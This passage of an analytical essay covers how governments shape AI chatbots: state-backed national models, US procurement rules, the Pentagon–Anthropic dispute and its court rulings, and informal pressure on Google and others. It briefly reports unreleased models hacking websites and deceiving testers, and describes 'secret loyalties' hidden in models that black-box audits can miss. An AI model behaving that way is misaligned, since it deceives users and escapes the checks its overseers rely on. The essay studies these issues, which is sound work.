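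Under such an owner, a model could acquire a slant without any law on AI. An entirely private developer would also fear Saudi speech laws. In 2022, an appeals court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student, to 34 years in prison over her activity on Twitter, though later rulings shortened the term. These are strong reasons to test how Humain Chat answers questions about the crown prince, but they don't show that its answers are slanted. A developer could cite cultural values both for a refusal to insult the Prophet and for a refusal to discuss a political prisoner, but only the second clearly serves the government.

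The Emirati model Falcon shows that state money doesn't always produce a national assistant in the full sense. A research institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi released Falcon's weights in 2023 for anyone to use. It had trained the early versions mostly on English web text, an odd choice if the main purpose were to teach Emiratis their government's values. Falcon brought the country prestige and technical skill. The version of ChatGPT that the UAE reportedly wanted would have been closer to a national assistant, even though an American company would have built it.

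Kazakhstan built a model for a more ordinary reason, which is that foreign companies have little commercial incentive to handle Kazakh well when Kazakh text is scarce online. Researchers at Nazarbayev University, which the state founded, released KazLLM in December 2024. They adapted it from Llama to work in Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish. As with Humain Chat, ownership shows who could influence the model, but only the model's answers can show whether anyone has.

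### The case for national models

The argument from language also applies to Russian. A model that learned mainly from English can write correct Russian and still miss jokes, idioms and school customs. *GigaChat Family* (2025) presents its models as the first collection designed and trained from scratch specifically for Russian.

Russians also have reason to worry about depending on foreign suppliers. The main American chatbots block Russian IP addresses, so people there usually need a VPN. A hospital or tax office can't run on a service that might disappear over a foreign policy dispute. But the Russian alternatives rely on Chinese designs and imported chips, so a national model may only change which country Russia depends on.

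Noels and colleagues argue that every model reflects its makers' choices, and they suggest that many models from different regions would be healthier than a few from one country. They would rather encourage local developers than impose strict rules. This works if people can compare models. A pensioner in Omsk who speaks only Russian, has never installed a VPN and uses the assistant on her phone gets one view, even if models abroad offer others.

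Sber is already offering such models to other governments. The Atlantic Council reports that the bank is looking for customers in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own AI but can't afford to build it. A buyer could ask for better support for its languages, or for a model that labels protests as security threats. Sber could also change the model later unless the contract gives the buyer control of the weights, updates and filters. Citizens of that country might then need to know what both their own government and Russia's wanted to understand the model's answers.

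Putin offers the most direct defense of national models. According to TV Rain, he argues that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly passes them on, so Russia must control how its own models behave. The experiment with scripted Chinese news supports his claim that models can influence people this way. But unnoticed influence is no less of a problem when it comes from people's own government, and it can also reach people abroad. A Russian speaker in Riga who asks Alice about Bucha may absorb the Russian state's values without noticing. Yandex could reduce this unnoticed influence by marking the answers that the state's values affect.

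## Purchasing conditions as public mandates

A government can influence how AI models behave without passing a law by writing the behavior it wants into its purchasing contracts. Companies that want the business agree to provide it. Russia's values check works partly this way, because passing it gives access to public procurement. The United States relies more heavily on purchasing. The First Amendment limits what the government can order a private company's chatbot to say, but a government agency can choose what it buys, like any other customer.

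Such terms bind only the seller, but they can change the products other customers get. A company can meet some terms with a system prompt or filter on the government's copy. But if a term requires different post-training, the company may prefer to change the model it sells to everybody, as with DeepSeek's R1, because one set of weights is cheaper than two. Agencies also get AI through resellers and inside ordinary office software, which gives developers another reason to build one model that satisfies both federal and private buyers.

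### Two principles and an exception

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", prohibits the model from manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas" and its developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into its output.

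The second principle exempts judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". "Prompted by" covers a partisan speech that the user asked for, and "readily accessible" seems to cover leanings that the developer openly states, for instance in a published system prompt. Read this way, the order bans a hidden slant but permits a disclosed one, which is close to the distinction between secret and open loyalties.

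In December 2025, Russell Vought, who heads the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to tell agencies how to apply the order. He quotes the exception but doesn't explain what "readily accessible" means, so it's unclear whether a link to a 60-page policy would count.

Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was trained and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For more sensitive uses, they can also ask about system prompts, filters and tests for political bias. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too.

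Agencies can also ask about any changes a vendor made to comply with regulations from a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". A department considering a chatbot could ask whether the developer had altered it for China or the United Arab Emirates. Few other rules give a buyer a reason to ask this.

The vendor gives its answer to the agency, however, and the memorandum does not require the agency to publish it. The question covers regulations, so a vendor could arguably leave out a change it made after a phone call from a foreign official. The wording would cover changes made for California but not those made for the federal government, which are the ones American citizens have most reason to ask about.

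### The GSA's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, set out to turn these policies into a standard clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and went further than the executive order. It named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a dogma and left out the exception for judgments that users can readily see. A vendor could therefore have broken the clause even if it had published its model's leanings.

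The March draft also gave the government a license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own "discretionary policies". But it didn't require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor would presumably have had to remove a filter that blocked questions about weapons, for example, but could have kept a reluctance it had trained into the model. The draft didn't specify what should happen if that reluctance led to a refusal.

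Industry objected, and the GSA published a new draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists new protections for trade secrets and for data that contractors already owned. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed a narrower license for the government. The ban on refusals had been part of that license, so the GSA may have narrowed or dropped the ban as well. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections. The ideological principles were among the disputed points.

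The GSA issued the final text in the autumn, and it took effect on October 19, 2026. The three versions differ most clearly on these points:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | No manipulation in favor of "ideological dogmas"; no intentional partisan judgments | Still included the "unbiased AI principles" | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective; ban on partisan judgments gone |
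| Suspending the AI's use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's bill for removing the AI after a termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the clause is a "class deviation", so it works as policy until the GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking with public comment. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service.

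The budget office's memorandum remains in force until December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. Agencies still have to write both principles into their contracts, even though the GSA's clause now deals mainly with truthfulness.

#### Who tests for neutrality

Neither principle obviously creates a loyalty to the government. Requiring a model to admit uncertainty, for example, helps whoever is asking the question. The danger is in how officials apply the rules, because they have to decide which answers are ideological. If they marked models down for accurate criticism of the president, vendors would have a reason to train models to avoid such criticism, and the neutrality rule would serve the president.

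The final clause lets the government test a model for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. The March draft expressly allowed it to keep its test questions and methods secret, even from the vendor. Like the Chinese regulator's unpublished questions, secret tests guard against models trained just to pass, but they also prevent outsiders from checking which answers the testers reward. The American tests would be easier to trust if the government published retired questions along with the answers that passed.

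### The demand for all lawful uses

While the GSA was drafting its clause, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) was already in a much fiercer dispute over vendors' policies with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute, most of which neither side contests.

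American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than its public terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

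That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract to buy AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and from anyone affiliated with the department. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill orders needed for national defense, and make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus treating the company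 as both a danger to national security and indispensable.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

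Afterwards, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

#### The arguments on each side

The department argued that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how the military fights, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

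An officer in combat can't wait to reach a supplier, which is a strong reason to want a contract without such limits. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supported the department, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

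Anthropic argued in part that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare safely, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law. A promise to obey the law would therefore not protect Americans from such surveillance. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The two restrictions were only written terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see the department's prompts. The dispute was more about what the department would promise than about what Claude did.

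The government's lawyers later relied on a different fear, that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivery to reflect its own moral judgments. That would be a secret loyalty with the company as the principal, at least if the change served Anthropic's interests and not just its ethics. The department's own tests might not catch such a loyalty, since *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that testers can miss one of this kind.

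But the same is true of every developer, including those that accept all the government's terms. The government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic, and cited the company's public criticism as a reason. A company with strong moral objections may have more motive to tamper with a model, but a company planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract and keep its objections private.

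### What the courts have decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the department had used two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement, and the designation made under a defense procurement law. The department could still stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means.

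On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the defense procurement law covers covert acts such as sabotage by an adversary, not open insistence on a contract term. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

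The other case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on April 8 the judges refused to suspend that designation. They weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict.

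At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25, the court ruled 2–1 for the department, with Henderson dissenting. The majority held that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 act and the Constitution because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

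The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. The department may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 act, but Lin's ruling forbids the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

The decision worries other suppliers too. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that it widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern is reasonable because a company can't easily tell how firmly it may bargain if bargaining can later count as evidence of danger.

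### Is a contract term a free bargain?

Vendors don't have to sell to the government, so a defender of purchasing conditions can compare an agency buying a chatbot to a school buying textbooks. Both spend public money and have to choose on some basis, and sellers who dislike the choice can sell to somebody else. On this view, a vendor that accepts a neutrality clause has made a deal, so "mandate" is the wrong word.

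That is right as long as a vendor that refuses loses only the sale. If the department had let its agreement with Anthropic lapse, Anthropic would have lost up to $200 million over two years, and the department would have bought from one of the other vendors that Hegseth said had never raised such concerns. Lin repeatedly noted that the department was free to do this.

The penalties went much further. The president's order covered agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's ban covered private companies whose business with Anthropic had nothing to do with the military. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the measures, and one partner switched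 to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Lin distinguished contractual power from sovereign power. The government acts as a customer when it ends a contract or declines to award one, but as a ruler when it makes a public example of a company to deter others. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is an even clearer case of sovereign power, because a company isn't bargaining if the government can order it to supply its product on the government's terms.

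A useful way to tell a bargain from compulsion is therefore to look at what happens to a company that refuses. By that test, the GSA's clause is a bargain, because a vendor that rejects it loses only federal orders. The demand to allow all lawful uses began as a bargain and became compulsion on February 24, when Hegseth attached penalties that reached beyond the contract. The appeals court's ruling makes the test harder to apply. The measure it upheld resembles a customer's choice in that the department decides what runs on its own systems, but it also stops other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on the department's work.

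Pressure can also exist without a threat, because a company that depends on federal contracts may accept terms it would refuse from a smaller customer. Even when both parties agree freely, the people the model affects have no part in the negotiation. For example, a claimant has no say in how an agency's chatbot may answer their letter. The vendor's consent makes a term fair to the vendor, but the claimant can know about the term only if it is disclosed.

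### What government-only models keep hidden

Anyone can read the general terms in Executive Order 14319, the budget office's memorandum and the GSA's clause, but much less is public about the models that developers adapt for government use.

Since March 2025, Anthropic has supplied national security users with a separate line, Claude Gov. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and in some cases intervene. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. The monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

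Agencies have ordinary reasons to want such versions. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens need answers that a company might sensibly withhold from the public. Intelligence analysts have little use for a model that refuses to work with classified material or descriptions of violence.

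But a journalist or academic can't test a model that runs only on classified systems. The department and its cloud providers test each version of Claude Gov before they approve it, but they don't have to show the results to anyone independent of the government and its suppliers. The memorandum's requirements also don't apply to national security systems, so agencies don't have to ask the questions about bias and foreign changes that they can ask the vendor of an office assistant.

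The public also learns less from the phrase "all lawful uses" than it might expect, because secret legal interpretations of the kind Manes described could change what the contract permits without the vendor or the public knowing. A published limit, such as Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, depends less on the government's reading of the law, although the parties could still disagree about what counts as "mass".

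Secrecy can extend to civilian agencies as well. The March draft of the GSA's clause would have required vendors to treat any model they customized for the government as the government's confidential information. Suppose an immigration office had a vendor fine-tune a model to look for reasons to doubt asylum claims. The applicants and their lawyers would see only the decisions. Because the model would be deliberately trained to favor the office's aims without their knowledge, it would meet the inclusive definition of a secret loyalty, even though the office was using its own tool under a valid contract.

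Refusing less often doesn't by itself give a model a loyalty, since the model is only doing more of what its operator asks, as most software does. But fewer refusals remove a possible check on illegal orders. Forethought's proposal to train AI systems to obey the law would preserve some of that check in government-only versions, provided that the developer had trained this behavior into the weights and the government had not asked for its removal.

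Without revealing operations, agencies could disclose that a government-only version of a model exists, what kinds of safeguards the developer removed, and who tested it. Most of what the public knows about Claude Gov is information of this kind, and much of the detail emerged because Anthropic sued and the government filed its whole administrative record on the public docket. If Anthropic had accepted the department's terms in February, there would have been no lawsuit and no such record.

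## Informal pressure on developers

The Pentagon presented its demands to Anthropic as written contract terms. Officials can also press a developer without a binding order, through a letter, a social media post or a phone call. Informal government pressure on a private company to change what it publishes or produces is called jawboning. *Jawboning*, a page from the Knight Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, treats some of this pressure as a legitimate part of governing and some as an attempt to censor public debate.

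### Persuasion, threats and orders

Suppose a minister dislikes a chatbot's account of a hospital scandal. If she sends the developer the official inquiry's report and argues that the answer is wrong, she is persuading. If she adds that the company's data center permit is under review, she is threatening. If she uses a statute to require a correction, she is giving an order. The company can usually challenge the order in court because the order has a text and a legal basis.

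Real messages are harder to classify because the line between demands and requests is blurry, as the Cato Institute (2022) points out, and people disagree about what counts as a threat. The minister might mention the permit in passing, or say nothing about it to an executive who already knows she controls it.

### What American courts ask

The leading American case on informal pressure is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission on young people's morals sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban anything, but a distributor who received the notices stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that this "system of informal censorship" violated the First Amendment. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) concludes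 from the case that officials cross the line when their suggestions amount to commands.

The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who headed New York's financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association after a school shooting. The NRA alleged that she also privately offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's over other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would violate the First Amendment if the NRA could prove it. Under this principle, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, officials can't do indirectly what the Constitution bars them from doing directly. They may criticize as forcefully as they like, but they may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression" (quoted in JURIST's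 *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling*, 2024).

Several appeals courts use four factors to tell persuasion from coercion: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The Congressional Research Service notes that the list isn't exhaustive and that courts often have to examine all the circumstances.

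In the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*, an appeals court ruled that officials also violate the First Amendment if they "significantly encourage" a company to suppress speech. The ruling drew heavy criticism, but the Knight Institute's *Jawboning as a Problem of Constitutional Evasion* (2023) defends the test. Encouragement matters for AI developers because officials can influence them without threats, for example by offering to speed up a permit. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2024 without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

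#### Why the cause is hard to prove

The plaintiffs in *Murthy*, two states and five social media users, wanted to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to remove posts, including posts about Covid-19. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that officials had played a role in some of the platforms' decisions. But the lower courts had not found that the officials caused any particular removal, and the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts. The justices held, six to three, that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions, as Howe notes in *Justices side with Biden over government’s influence on social media content moderation*.

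That link would be even harder to prove for a chatbot. When a platform deletes a post, the author notices, and lawyers can compare the date with the officials' emails. A chatbot's answer has no such author to notice a change, and it may differ by chance from one run to the next or because the company updated the model for other reasons. Users who missed information would also struggle to sue, because the justices denied standing to plaintiffs who sued as listeners without a specific connection to the speakers.

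### India and Gemini's answer about Modi

In February 2024, a journalist complained about how Google's chatbot, Gemini, had answered when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. It gave no clear answer when asked about other leaders, including Donald Trump.

On February 23, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, warned on social media that the answer violated India's IT rules and several provisions of the criminal code, according to Outlook Business' *Gemini Not Always Reliable In Responding To Prompts*. Google responded the next day. In a statement quoted in the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, the company said it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and warned that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics, but it didn't say what it had changed.

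The ministry also sent Google a notice, and Google apologized. The public learned of the apology from Chandrasekhar, who told the Times of India about it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query*. Google gave users a general warning about reliability, but the account of its dealings with the government came from a politician with an interest in looking tough.

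A week later, on March 1, the ministry issued an advisory to the whole industry. MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms* (2024) accused platforms of neglecting their legal duties. Companies would need the government's "explicit permission" to offer Indian users "under-testing / unreliable" models, as quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. They would also have to label such models and warn users about errors. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India’s New AI Advisory* (2024) linked the advisory to Gemini's answer and the approaching national election.

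Advisories aren't binding rules under Indian law, as IAPP's *India’s foray into regulating AI* explains, so the ministry was asking for a licensing system that no law had created. Two weeks later, on March 15, the ministry issued a new version without the demand for permission, a change that JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) attributes to ambiguities in the old one. Nachiappan (2024), in *India’s Nimble AI Approach*, sees the retreat as a sign of agility. Publication also helped, because lawyers and companies could read the advisory and object to it, which they couldn't do with the private notice to Google.

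Between the two advisories, Google announced that Gemini would stop answering some questions about the Indian election. Google had announced similar limits in December 2023, two months before the dispute, as a precaution for the coming year's elections, so the later announcement may not have been a concession to the ministry. The timing of a change is weak evidence of its cause, even when an official has made an open threat.

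### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' responses to a prompt to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". In his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, Bailey accuses all four companies' products of giving deeply misleading answers, but he names only three that ranked Trump last, leaving out Microsoft's Copilot.

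Bailey demanded to know whether the companies had trained their systems to treat political views differently. He also wanted all internal records on how they select or censor inputs, and documents explaining why the chatbots appeared to rank Trump low. He cited Missouri's consumer protection law, which lets him investigate deceptive business practices, and warned that the companies might lose a federal protection from liability for content that others create. A state attorney general can't remove that protection, but he can sue, and a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins.

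Under the four factors, this looks more like a threat than criticism, because Bailey had enforcement powers and named the law he might use. It was also strange to call the ranking deceptive. Bailey could cite Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, and other parts of Trump's record could support the chatbots' answers, but how much each should count is a matter of opinion. If a developer trained its model to move the president up the list, users would get a view chosen to satisfy an official and would probably take it for the model's assessment.

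Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* contrasts the letters with a campaign by Representative Jim Jordan, who complained that technology companies put right-wing views at a disadvantage. Bailey complained, in effect, that the companies weren't censoring their models enough. His own state had brought the *Murthy* case against federal pressure on platforms, and he cites that lawsuit with pride in his press release.

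No public evidence shows that any of the four companies changed its model or told users anything in response. Bailey published all four letters, but the companies' replies are not public, so outsiders might not be able to tell a quiet concession from a refusal.

### A senator's complaint and Gemma

On October 29, 2025, a US Senate committee held a hearing on how the government had "jawboned" technology companies into silencing Americans. At the hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained about Gemma, a family of small Google models with downloadable weights. Gemma had generated a fabricated child rape accusation against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, along with a statement that Blackburn had defended him.

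The next day, Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive with a second example. Her letter says that when someone asked Gemma whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model made up a relationship with a state trooper that included nonconsensual acts, and gave links to news articles that didn't exist (Blackburn, 2025). She asked Google to explain the error, describe its tests and its work against political bias, and list its plans to stop similar answers, within a week. She told the company to shut the model down "until you can control it".

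Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and announced the removal on October 31. Its public explanation, quoted in VentureBeat's *Developers beware*, was that non-developers had been asking a developer tool factual questions and it wanted "to prevent this confusion". Developers could still use Gemma through the API.

Google's private reply to Blackburn apparently put more weight on the false accusations. According to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), the company argued that hallucinations are unavoidable in language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficiently reduced the risk. This is the senator's summary, written to criticize the reply. If it is accurate, Google gave users only the milder reason for the withdrawal, avoiding confusion, while presenting it to a senator as a remedy for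 defamation. Both reasons could be true.

The senator's letter probably influenced the timing, since Google acted within about a day. But she had no power to punish the company on her own, and Google had other reasons to act, since the model's accusations were false and Starbuck had sued the company earlier that month. The withdrawal removed a source of made-up criminal accusations and did not affect accurate criticism of Blackburn, so it would be a stretch to call it a political favor.

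The removal also had limited effect. Blackburn pointed out that developers had already built copies of the weights into hundreds of other products, which Google couldn't change. By April 2026, Google was offering two versions of the newer Gemma 4 in AI Studio, according to The Next Web (2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Courts can enforce these formal demands for evidence, so they aren't jawboning. But they require a company only to hand over documents or testify, not to change a model. If a company changes a model in the hope of ending the investigation, it is responding to informal pressure.

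Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each of the FTC's demands ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The demands followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. A consumer protection agency has good reason to investigate these incidents, and nothing known about the demands concerns the models' political answers.

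The agency had already said in public that it was investigating the two companies. An anonymous source provided the details of the demands. A spokesperson then confirmed to CBS News that the agency had sent them, but declined to comment further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

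On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The company was pitching its shares to investors that day and had told them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Its IPO filing also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

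Curi thinks the agency's focus on Anthropic appears to support that warning. The evidence is mixed, because OpenAI received a demand for documents too, and the FTC said people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a change to a model because of the investigation. If Anthropic makes such a change, securities law gives it a reason to tell investors about anything that matters to its business, but users may hear only that the new model is safer.

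### Has the company only changed its own policy?

A developer that gives in to officials can argue that it has adopted a policy of its own. No law required the change. Its managers chose it after considering a complaint, and they can reverse it at any time. Companies regularly change their products after complaints from customers and journalists, and some refuse officials outright, as Anthropic did. *Murthy* gives the argument some support, since the justices found that platforms had often used their own judgment even while officials were pressing them.

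The company is responsible for what it decides, even though an official's threat can be the cause of the decision. A shopkeeper who pays protection money also has a policy of paying, but customers who ask why prices have gone up would still want to know about the racketeer.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, interprets *Vullo* to mean that courts should examine the government's conduct rather than the private party's. On that reading, an official who threatened a company can't avoid blame by arguing that the company made the final decision.

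In a hypothetical case, a chatbot tells users that a finance minister ignored two warnings before a bank failed, and cites a public audit. An aide to the minister calls an executive at the company that develops the chatbot, complains that the answer is unfair, and mentions the company's pending merger. A week later, the chatbot says only that several factors contributed to the failure. In its release notes, the company promises "improved quality on current affairs".

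The change could be a real improvement. If the chatbot had confused two ministers, the company should correct the answer no matter who complained. The company's records could help establish why it made the change. If the company had ignored the same complaint from ordinary users, the caller's position probably made the difference. If its own tests rated the old answer as more accurate, the release notes gave a false reason.

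Checking whether the chatbot still names opposition politicians who ignored warnings would also help, but equal treatment doesn't prove the change was innocent. Gemini had been direct about Modi and evasive about other leaders. Making it evasive about Modi too would have treated the leaders consistently, but it would also have given the minister what he wanted.

On the inclusive view, if the old answer was accurate and the call caused the change, the chatbot has a secret loyalty to the finance minister, though only on this subject. This is true even if the company acted for the sake of its merger and not out of devotion to the minister, just as an employee who sells secrets to a competitor for money still serves the competitor.

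Calling the change a quality fix makes the deception worse, because it gives an innocent explanation to users who noticed the difference and might have looked for the reason. Even OpenAI's promise to mark legally required omissions might not help, because no law required this omission.

### The case for letting officials speak

Officials often have good reasons to contact a developer. A health agency may discover that a chatbot is giving parents the wrong dose of a medicine, or an election office may find that a chatbot is giving voters the wrong polling date. If the law forbade all such contact, these errors would last longer. The Knight Institute's *In Jawboning Cases, There’s No Getting Away From Contextual Analysis* argues that officials can, and sometimes should, talk to companies about what they publish, as long as the officials don't coerce them.

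Lakier (2026) adds the democratic argument that a few profitable companies have great power over public debate, and that pressure from elected officials can make them more responsive to the public's concerns. Voters may want a senator to complain when a chatbot falsely accuses people of crimes, and a senator who is falsely accused should be as free to object as anyone else.

This is a convincing defense of criticism, but not of threats or secrecy, which are separate problems. Chandrasekhar invoked the criminal code in public, where anyone could judge whether he was right. An election office might send a company a polite private email about a wrong date in its model's answer. That threatens nobody, but it leaves users unaware that the government influenced the new answer. Officials could remain free to speak while companies tell the public when an official's complaint led to a change.

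### What publishing requests would reveal

The Knight Institute's *Jawboning* initiative promotes transparency about government interference in social media. An AI developer could apply this idea by publishing a log of the requests it gets from officials. A useful entry would give the date, the office that made the request, the model's answer it concerned, any law or consequence the official mentioned, and what the company did.

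If a company published a log of officials' requests, testers would know which answers to compare before and after each request. Journalists could see whether one ministry complained mainly about its critics, and an official who expected the call to be published might not add pressure by mentioning a merger. The log should include requests the company refused, because they show where officials tried to interfere and failed.

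In the Indian case, a log could have shown the ministry's notice and Google's full reply, so the public wouldn't have had to rely on the minister's account. In Missouri, the letters were already public, so a log would have added less unless the companies also published their answers. In the Gemma case, it would have put Google's private explanation next to its public one.

Even with a complete log of government contacts, readers couldn't tell whether a request caused a change. The log would also omit cases where executives avoid a subject before any official calls, and pressure that comes through an investor or business partner. Officials who wanted to keep their requests out of the log could make them in conversation instead of by email. A company that gave in out of fear would have the least incentive to record the call honestly, though governments could make omissions easier to catch by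 publishing lists of the companies they contacted.

Some details would have to stay private. If police ask a developer to stop a chatbot from giving out a stalking victim's address, publishing the full request would repeat the address. The company could instead publish the type of request and the office that made it, and let an independent auditor read the rest. Delaying publication would make sense when a request concerns an active investigation, as long as the company eventually discloses the request. Unless a law forbids disclosure, the company can make these choices itself.

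## Secret orders and the ban on revealing them

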